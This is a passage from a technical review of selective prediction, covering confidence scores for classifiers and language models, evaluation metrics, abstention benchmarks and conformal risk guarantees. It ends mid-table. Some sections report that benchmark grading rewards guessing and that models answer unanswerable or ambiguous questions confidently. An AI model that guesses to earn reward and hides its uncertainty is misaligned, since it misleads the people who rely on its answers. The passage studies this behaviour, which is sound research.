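The benchmark has limits. Pugnana and colleagues trained one network design per dataset, from scratch, on datasets of at most about 300,000 examples. They resampled the test set to estimate uncertainty but used a single split of the data, so the results don't show how much a method's performance varies between training runs. They did not test the methods on text or audio.

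Jaeger and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*. They tested scores from research communities that had rarely compared their methods, and softmax confidence performed best overall. In Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 results, however, self-adaptive training and the ensemble both had smaller gaps than softmax confidence, though perhaps partly because they were more accurate.

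Across the experiments, softmax confidence is a hard baseline to beat, and an ensemble is a good choice for designers who have the resources to train several networks. But the agreement score beat softmax confidence on three image datasets, and some networks have a softmax confidence that is clearly defective.

### How label smoothing damages the score

Label smoothing is one cause of such defects, and it lowered AUROC in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. It takes a small share of the training target from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Developers use it because it often improves accuracy.

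Xia and colleagues (2024) explain the damage in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It*. During training, the average push on a class's logit is proportional to the difference between the probability that the network gives to that class and the average target. Without smoothing, the average target for the predicted class is q, the probability that the prediction is correct. With smoothing of strength s and K classes, it is (1 − s)q + s/K. Smoothing therefore adds a downward push of

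s(q − 1/K).

Smoothing pushes the top logit down most on the inputs where confidence should be highest, because the push grows with q, the probability that the answer is right. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the push is 0.085 at q = 0.95 and 0.04 at q = 0.5.

If the network matched its targets exactly, this would still leave the two inputs in the right order, with softmax confidences of 0.865 and 0.46. Real networks match their targets only roughly, so any damage to the ranking depends on how training proceeds, and a designer has to measure it.

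### Repairing the score with logit normalisation

Cattelan and Silva found a way to repair a classifier's confidence score without retraining the classifier. They divide the logits z by their p-norm, (Σ|z|^p)^(1/p), and use the largest normalised logit as the confidence score. The designer picks p using held-out data.

Normalisation removes the overall size of the logits. For example, the logits (4, 1, 1) give a softmax confidence of 0.91, and (8, 2, 2) give 0.995. With p = 2, both get a normalised score of 0.94, because they differ only in scale. Discarding the scale improves the ranking when the scale is misleading about correctness, but can make it worse when the scale is informative. A designer should therefore compare softmax confidence with the normalised score on marked answers.

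Normalisation divides the logits by a positive number. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so the classifier's answers stay the same, and any improvement in selective risk at the same coverage must come from how the confidence score ranks them. Cattelan and Silva found considerable gains for many ImageNet classifiers, including ones whose risk had risen at low coverage. After normalisation, a classifier's selective performance depended almost entirely on its accuracy. Xia and colleagues found that normalisation also recovers performance lost to label smoothing.

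Some of the reported advantages of newer scores may therefore come from comparing them with a broken baseline. A comparison with softmax confidence is more informative if it includes the normalised logit and a description of how the network was trained.

### How the summary measure can change the winner

Researchers often reduce the risk-coverage curve to one number, and the choice of number can change which method looks best. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks of the highest-scoring 1, 2, …, n answers. Excess AURC, the gap area from the earlier experiments, is AURC minus the value it would have if the same answers were perfectly ranked.

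For the ten marked answers from earlier, AURC is 0.222. If all four errors had the lowest scores, it would be 0.113, so the excess is 0.109.

AURC gives great weight to errors near the top of the ranking. An error in position k affects every average from k onwards, so it adds

(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n) / n.

With ten answers ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds 0.293 and one in fifth place adds 0.085. One confident mistake or one wrong label in the test set can therefore dominate the result.

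*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) proposes a different area, AUGRC. It replaces selective risk with the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer, which is selective risk times coverage. A wrong answer ranked kth out of n adds (n − k + 1)/n² to the area. With ten answers, that is 0.10 for an error in first place and 0.06 for one in fifth. For the ten marked answers, AUGRC is 0.15. Their SELE loss is the same, because both measures count, for each wrong answer, how many answers rank no higher than it does.

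For one fixed classifier and scores without ties, AUGRC ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC. If w of n answers are wrong, AUGRC is the sum of w(w + 1)/2 and the number of misordered pairs, divided by n². The ten answers have four errors and five misordered pairs, so their AUGRC is (10 + 5)/100 = 0.15. Across classifiers, AUGRC also improves with accuracy, which AUROC doesn't measure.

The three areas can produce three different rankings. Each system below has answered ten questions.

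| System | Positions of wrong answers | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.11 |
| B | 4, 5 | 0.194 | 0.163 | 0.13 |
| C | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.113 | 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 5 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.06 |

System D is best by AURC and AUGRC, but C is best by excess AURC, which doesn't penalise C for having four times as many errors as D. Systems A and B have the same accuracy, but AURC and AUGRC rank them in opposite orders because A's most confident answer is wrong and B has two errors in the middle of its confidence ranking.

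Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that using AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, substantially changed the ranking on five of them. Whether one score beats another can therefore depend on the metric used to compare them.

A designer who knows the intended coverage can avoid the choice by comparing A and B at that coverage. At 30% coverage, A gets one in three answers wrong and B gets none wrong. At 50% coverage, A gets one in five wrong and B gets two in five wrong.

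## Can a score tell a language model when to answer?

For short factual questions, several scores rank a language model's answers well enough to make a threshold useful. The rule is the same as for classifiers, but the correctness probability q is harder to estimate because a language model can write anything instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes.

One difficulty is that a language model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Some questions have no answer, such as who won a match that never took place. Others are ambiguous, such as "Who won the World Cup?", where the answer depends on the sport and year. With a classifier, whoever wrote the list of classes has already settled most of these problems.

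### Token probability

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Each extra token lowers the product, so longer answers look less certain. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean over the n tokens:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

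For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their length-normalised probability is 0.71. Some systems instead use the mean negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the length-normalised probability (0.34 here), so it ranks answers identically.

This score needs no extra computation, but it depends on the answer's wording as well as the fact it states. Suppose a model always gives Australia's capital as Canberra but is equally likely to begin its answer with "Canberra" or "The". The one-token answer "Canberra" then scores only 0.5. Long reasoning before the answer creates another problem, because most of the tokens are not part of the answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) therefore also tests a version that averages over only the final answer's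 tokens.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. The model answers the same question several times, with random sampling so that the answers can vary. A second, smaller model checks each pair of answers and puts them in the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the distribution of answers across the groups.

Suppose ten samples for the capital of Australia come out as follows:

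| Wording | Samples | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 | Canberra |
| "It is Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

The groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.80 using natural logarithms. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.47. If all ten samples meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero however they were worded.

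Entropy measures how spread out the samples are, so it is 0.80 here whether the system replies "Canberra" or "Sydney". Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* that some researchers call this spread "uncertainty" and reserve "confidence" for belief in one particular answer. Self-consistency, the share of samples that agree with the reply, is a confidence score in this sense. It is 0.7 for Canberra and 0.2 for Sydney. Zollo and colleagues point out that this share is not the probability that the reply is correct, although it tracked accuracy in their experiments.

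Both scores take a lot of compute because they need many samples for every question. Zollo and colleagues reduce this by training a predictor on pairs of responses. A response's self-consistency is the chance that a second response to the same question agrees with it. Whether one pair agrees is a very noisy measurement of that chance, but a predictor trained on many pairs learns the average for similar questions. Once the predictor is trained, the model has to answer each new question only once.

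### Asking the model about its own answer

Two other scores come from the model's judgement of its own answer. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses both as baselines. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when it is shown its answer in a second pass and asked whether that answer is correct. Stated confidence is a number between 0 and 100 that the model writes.

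A model's token probabilities can disagree with the confidence it states. For example, it might give "True" a probability of 0.7 and still write "95". Stated confidence works even when the developer doesn't reveal token probabilities, but a coarse scale creates ties. *Knowing When Not to Answer* uses ratings from 1 to 5, which leave only four thresholds to try.

### Probes on internal activations

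A probe is a small classifier whose input is a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses logistic regression as its probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. The probe uses the activations at the last token before the model begins its answer to predict whether the answer will be right. Training it requires a set of the model's answers that a person or another model has marked right or wrong.

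A probe at this position lets the system abstain before it starts writing an answer, but the probe gives the same score whatever the model goes on to write. That matters little if the model nearly always gives the same answer to a question, but more if the answer depends on a long and partly random chain of reasoning.

### When the model repeats a wrong answer

Semantic entropy fails when a model is consistently wrong. If all ten sampled answers are "Sydney", the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten were "Canberra". Phillips and colleagues call this the "confidently wrong" regime. When Qwen3 4B, a small model, answered the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, they found a large cluster of answers at or near zero entropy. Some were right and some were wrong, and the probe often gave the wrong ones a higher risk.

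No threshold can separate answers with the same score. With ten samples, semantic entropy has at most 42 possible values, one for each possible combination of group sizes when ten answers are grouped by meaning, and every question with unanimous samples gets the lowest value. If 12% of the unanimous answers are wrong, the strictest threshold that still lets the model answer any questions gives a selective risk of 12%. Taking more samples would separate the questions on which the model occasionally gives a different answer, but those on which it always gives the same answer would still share the lowest score.

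Phillips and colleagues found that entropy-based scores could not bring Ministral 8B's selective risk on biomedical questions down to 15% at any worthwhile coverage.

### Adding a probe to entropy

To remedy this, Phillips and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the entropy and the probe's estimated risk of an error into one score. They used questions from TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and MedicalQA, which turns multiple-choice medical questions into open ones. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each set, and another language model marked the answers. The researchers used 70% of the questions for training, 15% to set thresholds and 15% for testing.

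The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| | BioASQ | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| | MedicalQA | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| | BioASQ | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| | MedicalQA | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
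| | BioASQ | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| | MedicalQA | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| | BioASQ | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| | MedicalQA | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

The table doesn't show consistent improvements over semantic entropy alone, although Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination brings consistent improvements. The combined score has a higher AUROC in only five of the twelve rows: all three test sets for Qwen and two for Gemma. It does worse for Llama and Ministral on every set. By excess AURC, the gap area used earlier for image classifiers, it does better in seven of the twelve rows. Each test set has only about 150 questions, so chance could explain many of these differences, but probably not the fall from 0.772 to 0.628 for Ministral on MedicalQA.

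The combination may do worse than entropy in seven rows because of how it was trained. The combining step learned its weights on the same questions the probe was trained on. A probe looks more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the combining step would tend to rely on it too much. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge a mild bias of this kind. In all seven rows, the combination's AUROC lies between those of entropy and the probe, as one would expect if the probe had too much weight. Fitting the combining step on questions the probe wasn't trained on would test this explanation.

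The probe was more useful alongside token probability, a much weaker score. Adding the probe raised AUROC in ten of the twelve cases. But the combination was always within 0.015 of the probe alone, so nearly all of the benefit came from the probe. A probe is therefore the better first choice for a designer who has enough computation for only one pass through the model. With enough computation for ten samples, semantic entropy is a strong score by itself, and the designer would need to test whether a probe improves it for the model in question.

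The decision can still rest on one number, because the combined score is a single number with one threshold. The probe adds information that entropy leaves out, so the combined score can separate two answers with zero entropy if the probe rates them differently. A weighted sum was enough to combine the two signals, since replacing it with a small neural network brought no consistent gain.

### Which label the score should predict

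Phillips and colleagues train and test their scores against whether the model's answers are correct. A designer who wants the model to abstain whenever a question is unanswerable or ambiguous needs a different safe-answer label. Refusing a harmful request is another decision, which *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) separates from abstaining due to uncertainty.

The two labels agree in principle on an unanswerable question. Any definite answer is wrong, so q is zero and an optimal correctness score would put the question at the bottom. But a probe trained only on trivia questions has been trained only on questions that have answers, so there is little reason to expect it to detect one that doesn't.

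When a question is ambiguous, the label for whether the answer is correct can conflict with the label for whether the model should have answered. Suppose a parent asks for the dose of a medicine without saying that it is for a child. The model assumes the patient is an adult and gives the correct adult dose. A grader whose answer key lists the adult dose would mark this as right, but the model should have asked who the patient was.

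Entropy works poorly for ambiguous questions because the model may never detect the ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the model answered wrongly. The models tended to answer one reading consistently and almost never responded with a clarifying question. Token probability also failed, because a generic reply that fits several readings can be very likely. Stated confidence was a better signal of ambiguity for some models.

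The opposite error also occurs. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that variability in the output raises the uncertainty of correct answers, so their scores overlap more with those of wrong answers. For example, a model asked ten times to name a French river might say the Seine four times and the Loire and the Rhône three times each. The semantic entropy would be 1.09, although every answer is right. The question about the dose could have an entropy of zero, in which case a threshold would withhold the harmless answer about the river before the dangerous one about the dose.

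*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, describes a model's total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model doesn't know, and aleatoric uncertainty, which here comes from the vagueness of the question. Citing earlier work, it warns that scores for total uncertainty become much less reliable when questions are ambiguous. However, Phillips and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which consistency across samples beat likelihood, particularly on ambiguous questions. Both findings can be true, because a score can beat likelihood and still assign too little uncertainty to an ambiguous question.

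One remedy is to measure ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gave an error predictor both an uncertainty score and an ambiguity signal. Adding the ambiguity signal improved predictions for every model, dataset and uncertainty score tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA. Some of these predictors need training questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, which many fields lack. The predictors also still estimate only whether an answer is wrong, so a designer who wants the model to ask about the patient's age would have to train a predictor on when to ask instead.

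### Unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention because they have unknown answers, contain false premises, leave out necessary details, are subjective, or rest on outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which reasoning models train on. According to Ravikumar, that average covers only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

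These results concern what models do, but a model may contain a usable signal that doesn't affect whether it answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain. If so, a probe could catch some cases where the model should have abstained.

A signal for one kind of unanswerable question may not work for another. Hasanov and colleagues identified internal features associated with abstaining or committing to an answer, then strengthened or weakened them as the model read the question. In a model that answers questions about images, this worked best when the question didn't fit the image or the options didn't fit the question. Ordinary uncertainty scores remained competitive when the options lacked the right answer. In a small text model, the gains were clearest for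 mathematics and weaker for questions that required finding and connecting several facts. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no universal signal governs abstention. Combining several signals into one score is still possible, but it would require training examples of each kind of unanswerable question.

Larger commercial models also tend to answer unanswerable questions. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on only 4.9% and 1.2% of unanswerable questions about scientific images under an ordinary prompt. When the prompt also asked for a confidence rating, they abstained on 39.0% and 26.6%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

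### Scores that change during reasoning

When a model reasons at length, the system can update its score as the text grows. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) train a small probe to estimate, at each token, the probability that the final answer will be right. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed amount r. The system stops and abstains as soon as the estimate falls below r. At the end of the reasoning, this is Chow's rule with r = 1 − c.

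They tested the method on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with thresholds so strict that the models answered only 10% of them. Phi-3, which gets 16% of all the problems right, was right on 64% of those it answered, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. Qwen2.5, which gets 43% of all the problems right, was right on 91% of those it answered, compared with 75% for the best baseline.

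Before the reasoning ends, the decision to stop should depend on what the next step might show as well as on the current probability of success. Suppose that r is 0.5 and the estimate is now 0.4, so under the rule the model would stop. Suppose also that the next step will show whether the approach works, and is equally likely to raise the estimate to 0.8 or lower it to zero. Stopping now earns 0.5. Taking one more step, and then stopping only if the approach has failed, earns an average of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, ignoring any penalty for the extra step.

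Davidov and colleagues call this the option value of waiting. They prove that, with perfect estimates, their rule never does worse than always finishing the answer. They also prove that it is at least as good as deciding at a fixed point if unpromising reasoning cannot recover before that point. The best stopping rule in the example still compares one number with r, but that number is the expected reward from continuing with the option to stop later.

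### Do models act on their own confidence?

So far, the system outside the model has applied the threshold. A model can also decide for itself to say "I don't know", and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether its confidence influences that choice. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B replied to four-option factual questions with a single digit, without reasoning. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe models that do abstain under these prompts.

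The study had four phases:

- In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options, which gave a confidence score unaffected by any chance to abstain.
- In Phase 2, they saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
- In Phase 3, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence.
- In Phase 4, they told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold.

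In Phase 1, GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 questions right. In Phase 2, it abstained on 56.6% of the same 1,000 questions. An increase of 0.1 in its Phase 1 confidence lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 percentage points. Confidence was by far the best predictor tested, with a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of the question's difficulty, the question's topic or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. However, confidence alone left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of only 0.106 (1 would be perfect prediction).

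GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 77%. Abstention became less likely gradually as confidence rose, and the fitted curve implies that the model would still abstain roughly a quarter of the time at 100% confidence.

The model also used its score poorly. It declined more than half of the questions, but accuracy on those it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the separate questions used for calibration. If the same held here, answering only the 43.4% of questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of at least about 81%, because more errors among those answers would bring the AUROC below 0.90. The Phase 2 prompt may partly explain the difference. It warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, so the model may have been predicting whether a question was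 answerable rather than whether its answer would be correct.

Phase 3 tested whether confidence causally affects abstention, using activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's activations. Kumaran and colleagues calculated the vector as the difference between Gemma's average activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where it only slightly preferred its answer. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

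The researchers attribute 67.1% of this effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26.2% to a change in how confidence leads to a decision. The first figure is less informative than it seems because Gemma chooses whichever option has the highest probability, so changing the margin between the best answer and abstaining is almost the same as changing the decision. The researchers also built the vector from that margin. The experiment shows that they could control abstention from inside the network, but it doesn't cleanly separate confidence in an answer from a tendency to choose "abstain".

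Phase 4 shows that a model may not literally apply a threshold stated in its prompt. GPT-4o abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, and the standardised effects of the threshold and of confidence were similar, at 1.03 and 1.09. But when its confidence was 80%, it still abstained half the time if told to answer when more than about 46% sure. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the most effective one. Comparing a measured score with a threshold outside the model avoids these problems.

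In all four models, stated confidence also helped to predict abstention after accounting for the confidence computed from token probabilities, even though it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were only weakly to moderately correlated, at 0.3 to 0.4. Kumaran and colleagues infer that both partly reflect a richer internal signal. This is evidence about what drives the models' behaviour, but it doesn't show that the extra signal improves their decisions. In Gemma, a probe on the activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than the 0.62 for token-probability confidence.

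### Why grading can reward guessing

A model may have a useful confidence score and still answer every question because its developers have rewarded it for answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests grade language models like students in an exam where a blank earns nothing and a guess might earn a mark. They trace the first false statements to ordinary statistical errors in training, which arise when a model can't distinguish false statements from true ones. Such grading then helps these errors persist.

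Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with correctness probability q expects q − k(1 − q) points from answering. This is positive when

q > k/(1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of c = 1/(1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions and can only guess at the other 40, which have four options each. Without a penalty, guessing raises its score from 60 to about 70. If each wrong answer loses a point, the roughly 30 wrong guesses lower that to about 40, and the model does better to decline all 40 questions and score 60.

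Many prominent tests have no such penalty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Ravikumar adds that developers use some benchmarks for training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model gets zero training reward for anything but the right number, so the incentive to guess can change how the model behaves as well as where it ranks on a leaderboard.

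Ravikumar also cites a 2025 index with a fixed penalty of 1, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero, so the other 33 gained nothing by answering.

Kalai and colleagues want the creators of the main benchmarks to change their scoring, since adding separate tests for false statements would leave the existing incentive to guess in place. A designer using a finished model doesn't have to wait for new benchmarks. Grading affects whether the model answers, but its token probabilities or activations may still rank its answers well by how likely they are to be correct. If the resulting score is calibrated, the designer can set the threshold at k/(1 + k), where k is the actual harm of an error relative to the benefit of a correct answer.

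## What happens when the inputs change after the threshold is set?

If the inputs don't change, a designer with enough answers marked right or wrong can bound the selective risk of any score, even a poor one. After the inputs change, any share of the answers that pass the same threshold could be wrong. Moving the threshold fixes this only if the score still ranks the new inputs well.

### What a marked sample can guarantee

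Geifman and El-Yaniv based their 2017 guarantee on the binomial distribution. Suppose a designer fixes the threshold first, then marks m answers that pass it and finds k errors. The upper bound on the selective risk is the number b that solves

Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of finding k errors or fewer if the true selective risk is b. This probability falls as the risk rises. The true risk is therefore at most b with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample.

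When the sample has no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ. A sample of 342 answers with no errors supports a 2% bound at 99.9% confidence, because 0.98³⁴² is just under 0.001. With one error, the designer needs 458 answers for the same bound.

Usually the designer wants the lowest threshold that keeps the bound within a target. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts the calibration inputs by score and tries the middle score as the threshold. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about log₂ n steps for n calibration inputs.

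Each extra threshold increases the chance that a lucky sample will make one look safer than it is, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of steps when it computes each bound. With 25,000 calibration images there are 15 steps, which raises the number of error-free answers needed for the 2% bound from 342 to 476.

The proof has a small gap because it treats each threshold as fixed, although the later ones depend on errors found at the earlier ones. A designer can close the gap by listing the candidate thresholds in advance and dividing δ by their number. The search works best when risk falls steadily as the threshold rises. Otherwise, it can end at a threshold whose bound exceeds the target, so the designer should check the final bound before using the threshold.

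Geifman and El-Yaniv set the threshold for ImageNet on about 25,000 images and tested it on about 25,000 others. With a target error rate of 2% and δ = 0.001, the classifier ResNet-50 answered 59.35% of the test images. Its top five guesses did not include the true label for 1.89% of those. Their 2% guarantee comes from this result.

The published numbers don't support 99.9% confidence. On the calibration images, the model answered about 14,800 and got about 269 wrong. If the true risk were 2%, a count that low would occur in about one sample in 20, but 99.9% confidence allows only one in 1,000. The formula gives a bound of about 2.2% for a threshold fixed in advance, or 2.3% after the correction for 15 steps. The published bound for CIFAR-10 is also too low, at 1% instead of about 1.5%. The method is still sound, but guaranteeing 2% risk at 99.9% confidence would need a stricter threshold,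 which would lower coverage.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, sets a threshold so that an expected loss stays within a limit. As Doku summarises it, the loss must be bounded and monotone. For abstention, the loss can be 1 if the model answers an input wrongly and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold never increases this loss. With n calibration inputs and a limit α, the designer chooses the lowest threshold at which

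(number of inputs answered wrongly + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration inputs and a limit of 2%, the model may answer at most 19 of them wrongly. The probability that it answers the next input wrongly is then at most 2%.

This limit applies to all inputs, including those the model doesn't answer, so if the model answers 60% of inputs, the limit allows a selective risk of about 3.3%. The method can't control selective risk directly, because selective risk can rise with the threshold, as it did for the ten marked answers.

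The 2% is also an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample may lead to a higher error rate. The binomial bound limits the chance of such a sample to δ. *Learn then Test*, a 2021 method that Doku also describes, treats the choice of threshold as a multiple-testing problem. It can control a wider range of risks and resembles Geifman and El-Yaniv's search more closely.

All these guarantees apply to averages over inputs, so they don't limit the chance that a particular answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the scans a model answers come from an old scanner, and the model gets 20% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. The selective risk is 1.95%, which meets a 2% limit, but the model's answer for a patient scanned on the old scanner has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the old scanner later supplies half of the answered scans, the selective risk rises to 10.5%, even though the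 model is as accurate as before on each scanner.

### Proposition 6 and its worst case

Researchers call conformal methods "distribution-free" because their guarantees hold whatever the distribution of the data. The standard methods still assume that the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. This holds for independent draws from one unchanging distribution, but generally not when a hospital changes its scanners between calibration and use. Doku cites other conformal methods, designed for time series and drifting data, that change the calibration procedure to restore a guarantee.

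Prakash and colleagues state the general problem in Proposition 6. A threshold τ chosen on validation data guarantees a target risk in use only if some condition links the two sets of inputs. They give this example, where Y is the safe-answer label and R is the score:

P(Y = 0 | R ≥ τ) in use = P(Y = 0 | R ≥ τ) in validation.

Without such a condition, one can construct a distribution of inputs on which the threshold fails. It puts most or all of the probability on inputs that score at least τ but that the model should not answer. The rule depends only on the score, so the model answers them all. For example, on a stream of only the 269 calibration images that ResNet-50 answered wrongly, the selective risk would be 100%.

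The construction requires at least one input that scores τ or higher and that the model answers wrongly, but the proposition doesn't state this condition. If every input that scores at least τ is safe to answer, which would require the kind of score that Theorem 2 describes, the construction has no errors to move probability onto. The condition is easy to check for most real classifiers, because finding one such error is enough.

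The example condition is also stronger than necessary, since the risk in use only has to be no higher than in validation. And it nearly assumes the result the designer wants to guarantee. A more practical assumption limits how much more common any kind of input can become. Suppose the model answers 60% of inputs with a selective risk of 2%, so 1.2% of all inputs get a wrong answer. If no kind of input becomes more than three times as common, and the model's accuracy on each kind is unchanged, at most 3.6% of all inputs will get a wrong answer. If coverage is still 60%, which the designer can check without marking any answers, the selective risk is at most 6%. The factor of three has to come from knowledge of the setting, such as how many old scanners the hospital could bring back into use.

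Proposition 6 describes a worst case and doesn't say how likely it is. In practice, a change in the inputs can have three effects, and each needs a different repair:

- The threshold no longer meets the target, but the score still orders the inputs correctly.
- The order itself breaks.
- Inputs arrive for which none of the model's classes is right.

### When only the threshold is wrong

The first effect can occur even with an optimal score. For example, hard inputs could become more common while the four groups of inputs from Chow's problem keep their correctness probabilities.

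| Group | Correctness probability | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 40% | 10% |
| B | 0.90 | 30% | 30% |
| C | 0.80 | 20% | 40% |
| D | 0.50 | 10% | 20% |

A threshold that lets the model answer A and B used to give 70% coverage and a selective risk of 5.4%. It now gives 40% coverage and a risk of 8%. To stay within a 6% limit, the model can answer only A and a third of B, which together make up 20% of inputs.

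Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answers to any given input do not. The model's probability of being correct on each input also stays the same, so an optimal score remains optimal if the new inputs are of kinds that already occurred. If the designer knows the loss c from abstaining and has accurate correctness probabilities, even the threshold can stay at 1 − c, because Chow's rule compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from abstaining separately for each input. Only targets for an average over inputs, such as selective risk or coverage, require a new threshold.

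To reset the threshold for a risk target, the designer marks a fresh sample of answers to the new inputs as right or wrong and repeats the search. Resetting it for a coverage target requires only the confidence scores on the new inputs. A fall in coverage, say from 70% to 40%, is a useful warning, but risk can also rise while coverage stays the same.

Doku's experiments with MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings, include two changes that mostly left the order intact. A model predicted how users would rate films, and the score was based on how many ratings the model had already seen for the user or the film. In one test all the users were new, so the score counted only the film's ratings. In the other all the films were new, so it counted only the user's. Doku withheld the lowest-scoring 5% of predictions, then 10%, and so on up to 25%. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures how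 far predictions are from the true ratings. A violation is a step at which withholding more predictions raised the RMSE of the rest.

There were no violations for new users, and the RMSE fell from 1.057 to 1.012. For new films there was one violation, of only 0.0001. But large errors, which Doku defined as those in the top 5% during training, made up 15.0% of predictions for new users and 15.8% for new films, about three times the training rate. Part of this increase is probably ordinary overfitting, since the model had been fitted to the training ratings. Whatever the cause, a designer who had set the threshold from training errors would have been too optimistic, but could have fixed that with a stricter threshold.

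### When the order breaks

The same kind of score failed when Doku trained the model on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones. The table shows the RMSE of the remaining predictions. The recency score uses features such as the time since the user's or film's last rating, and the ensemble score measures disagreement between five models trained from different random starting points.

| Share withheld | New users, rating count | Later ratings, rating count | Later ratings, random | Later ratings, recency | Later ratings, ensemble |
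|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.028 | 1.021 | 1.014 |
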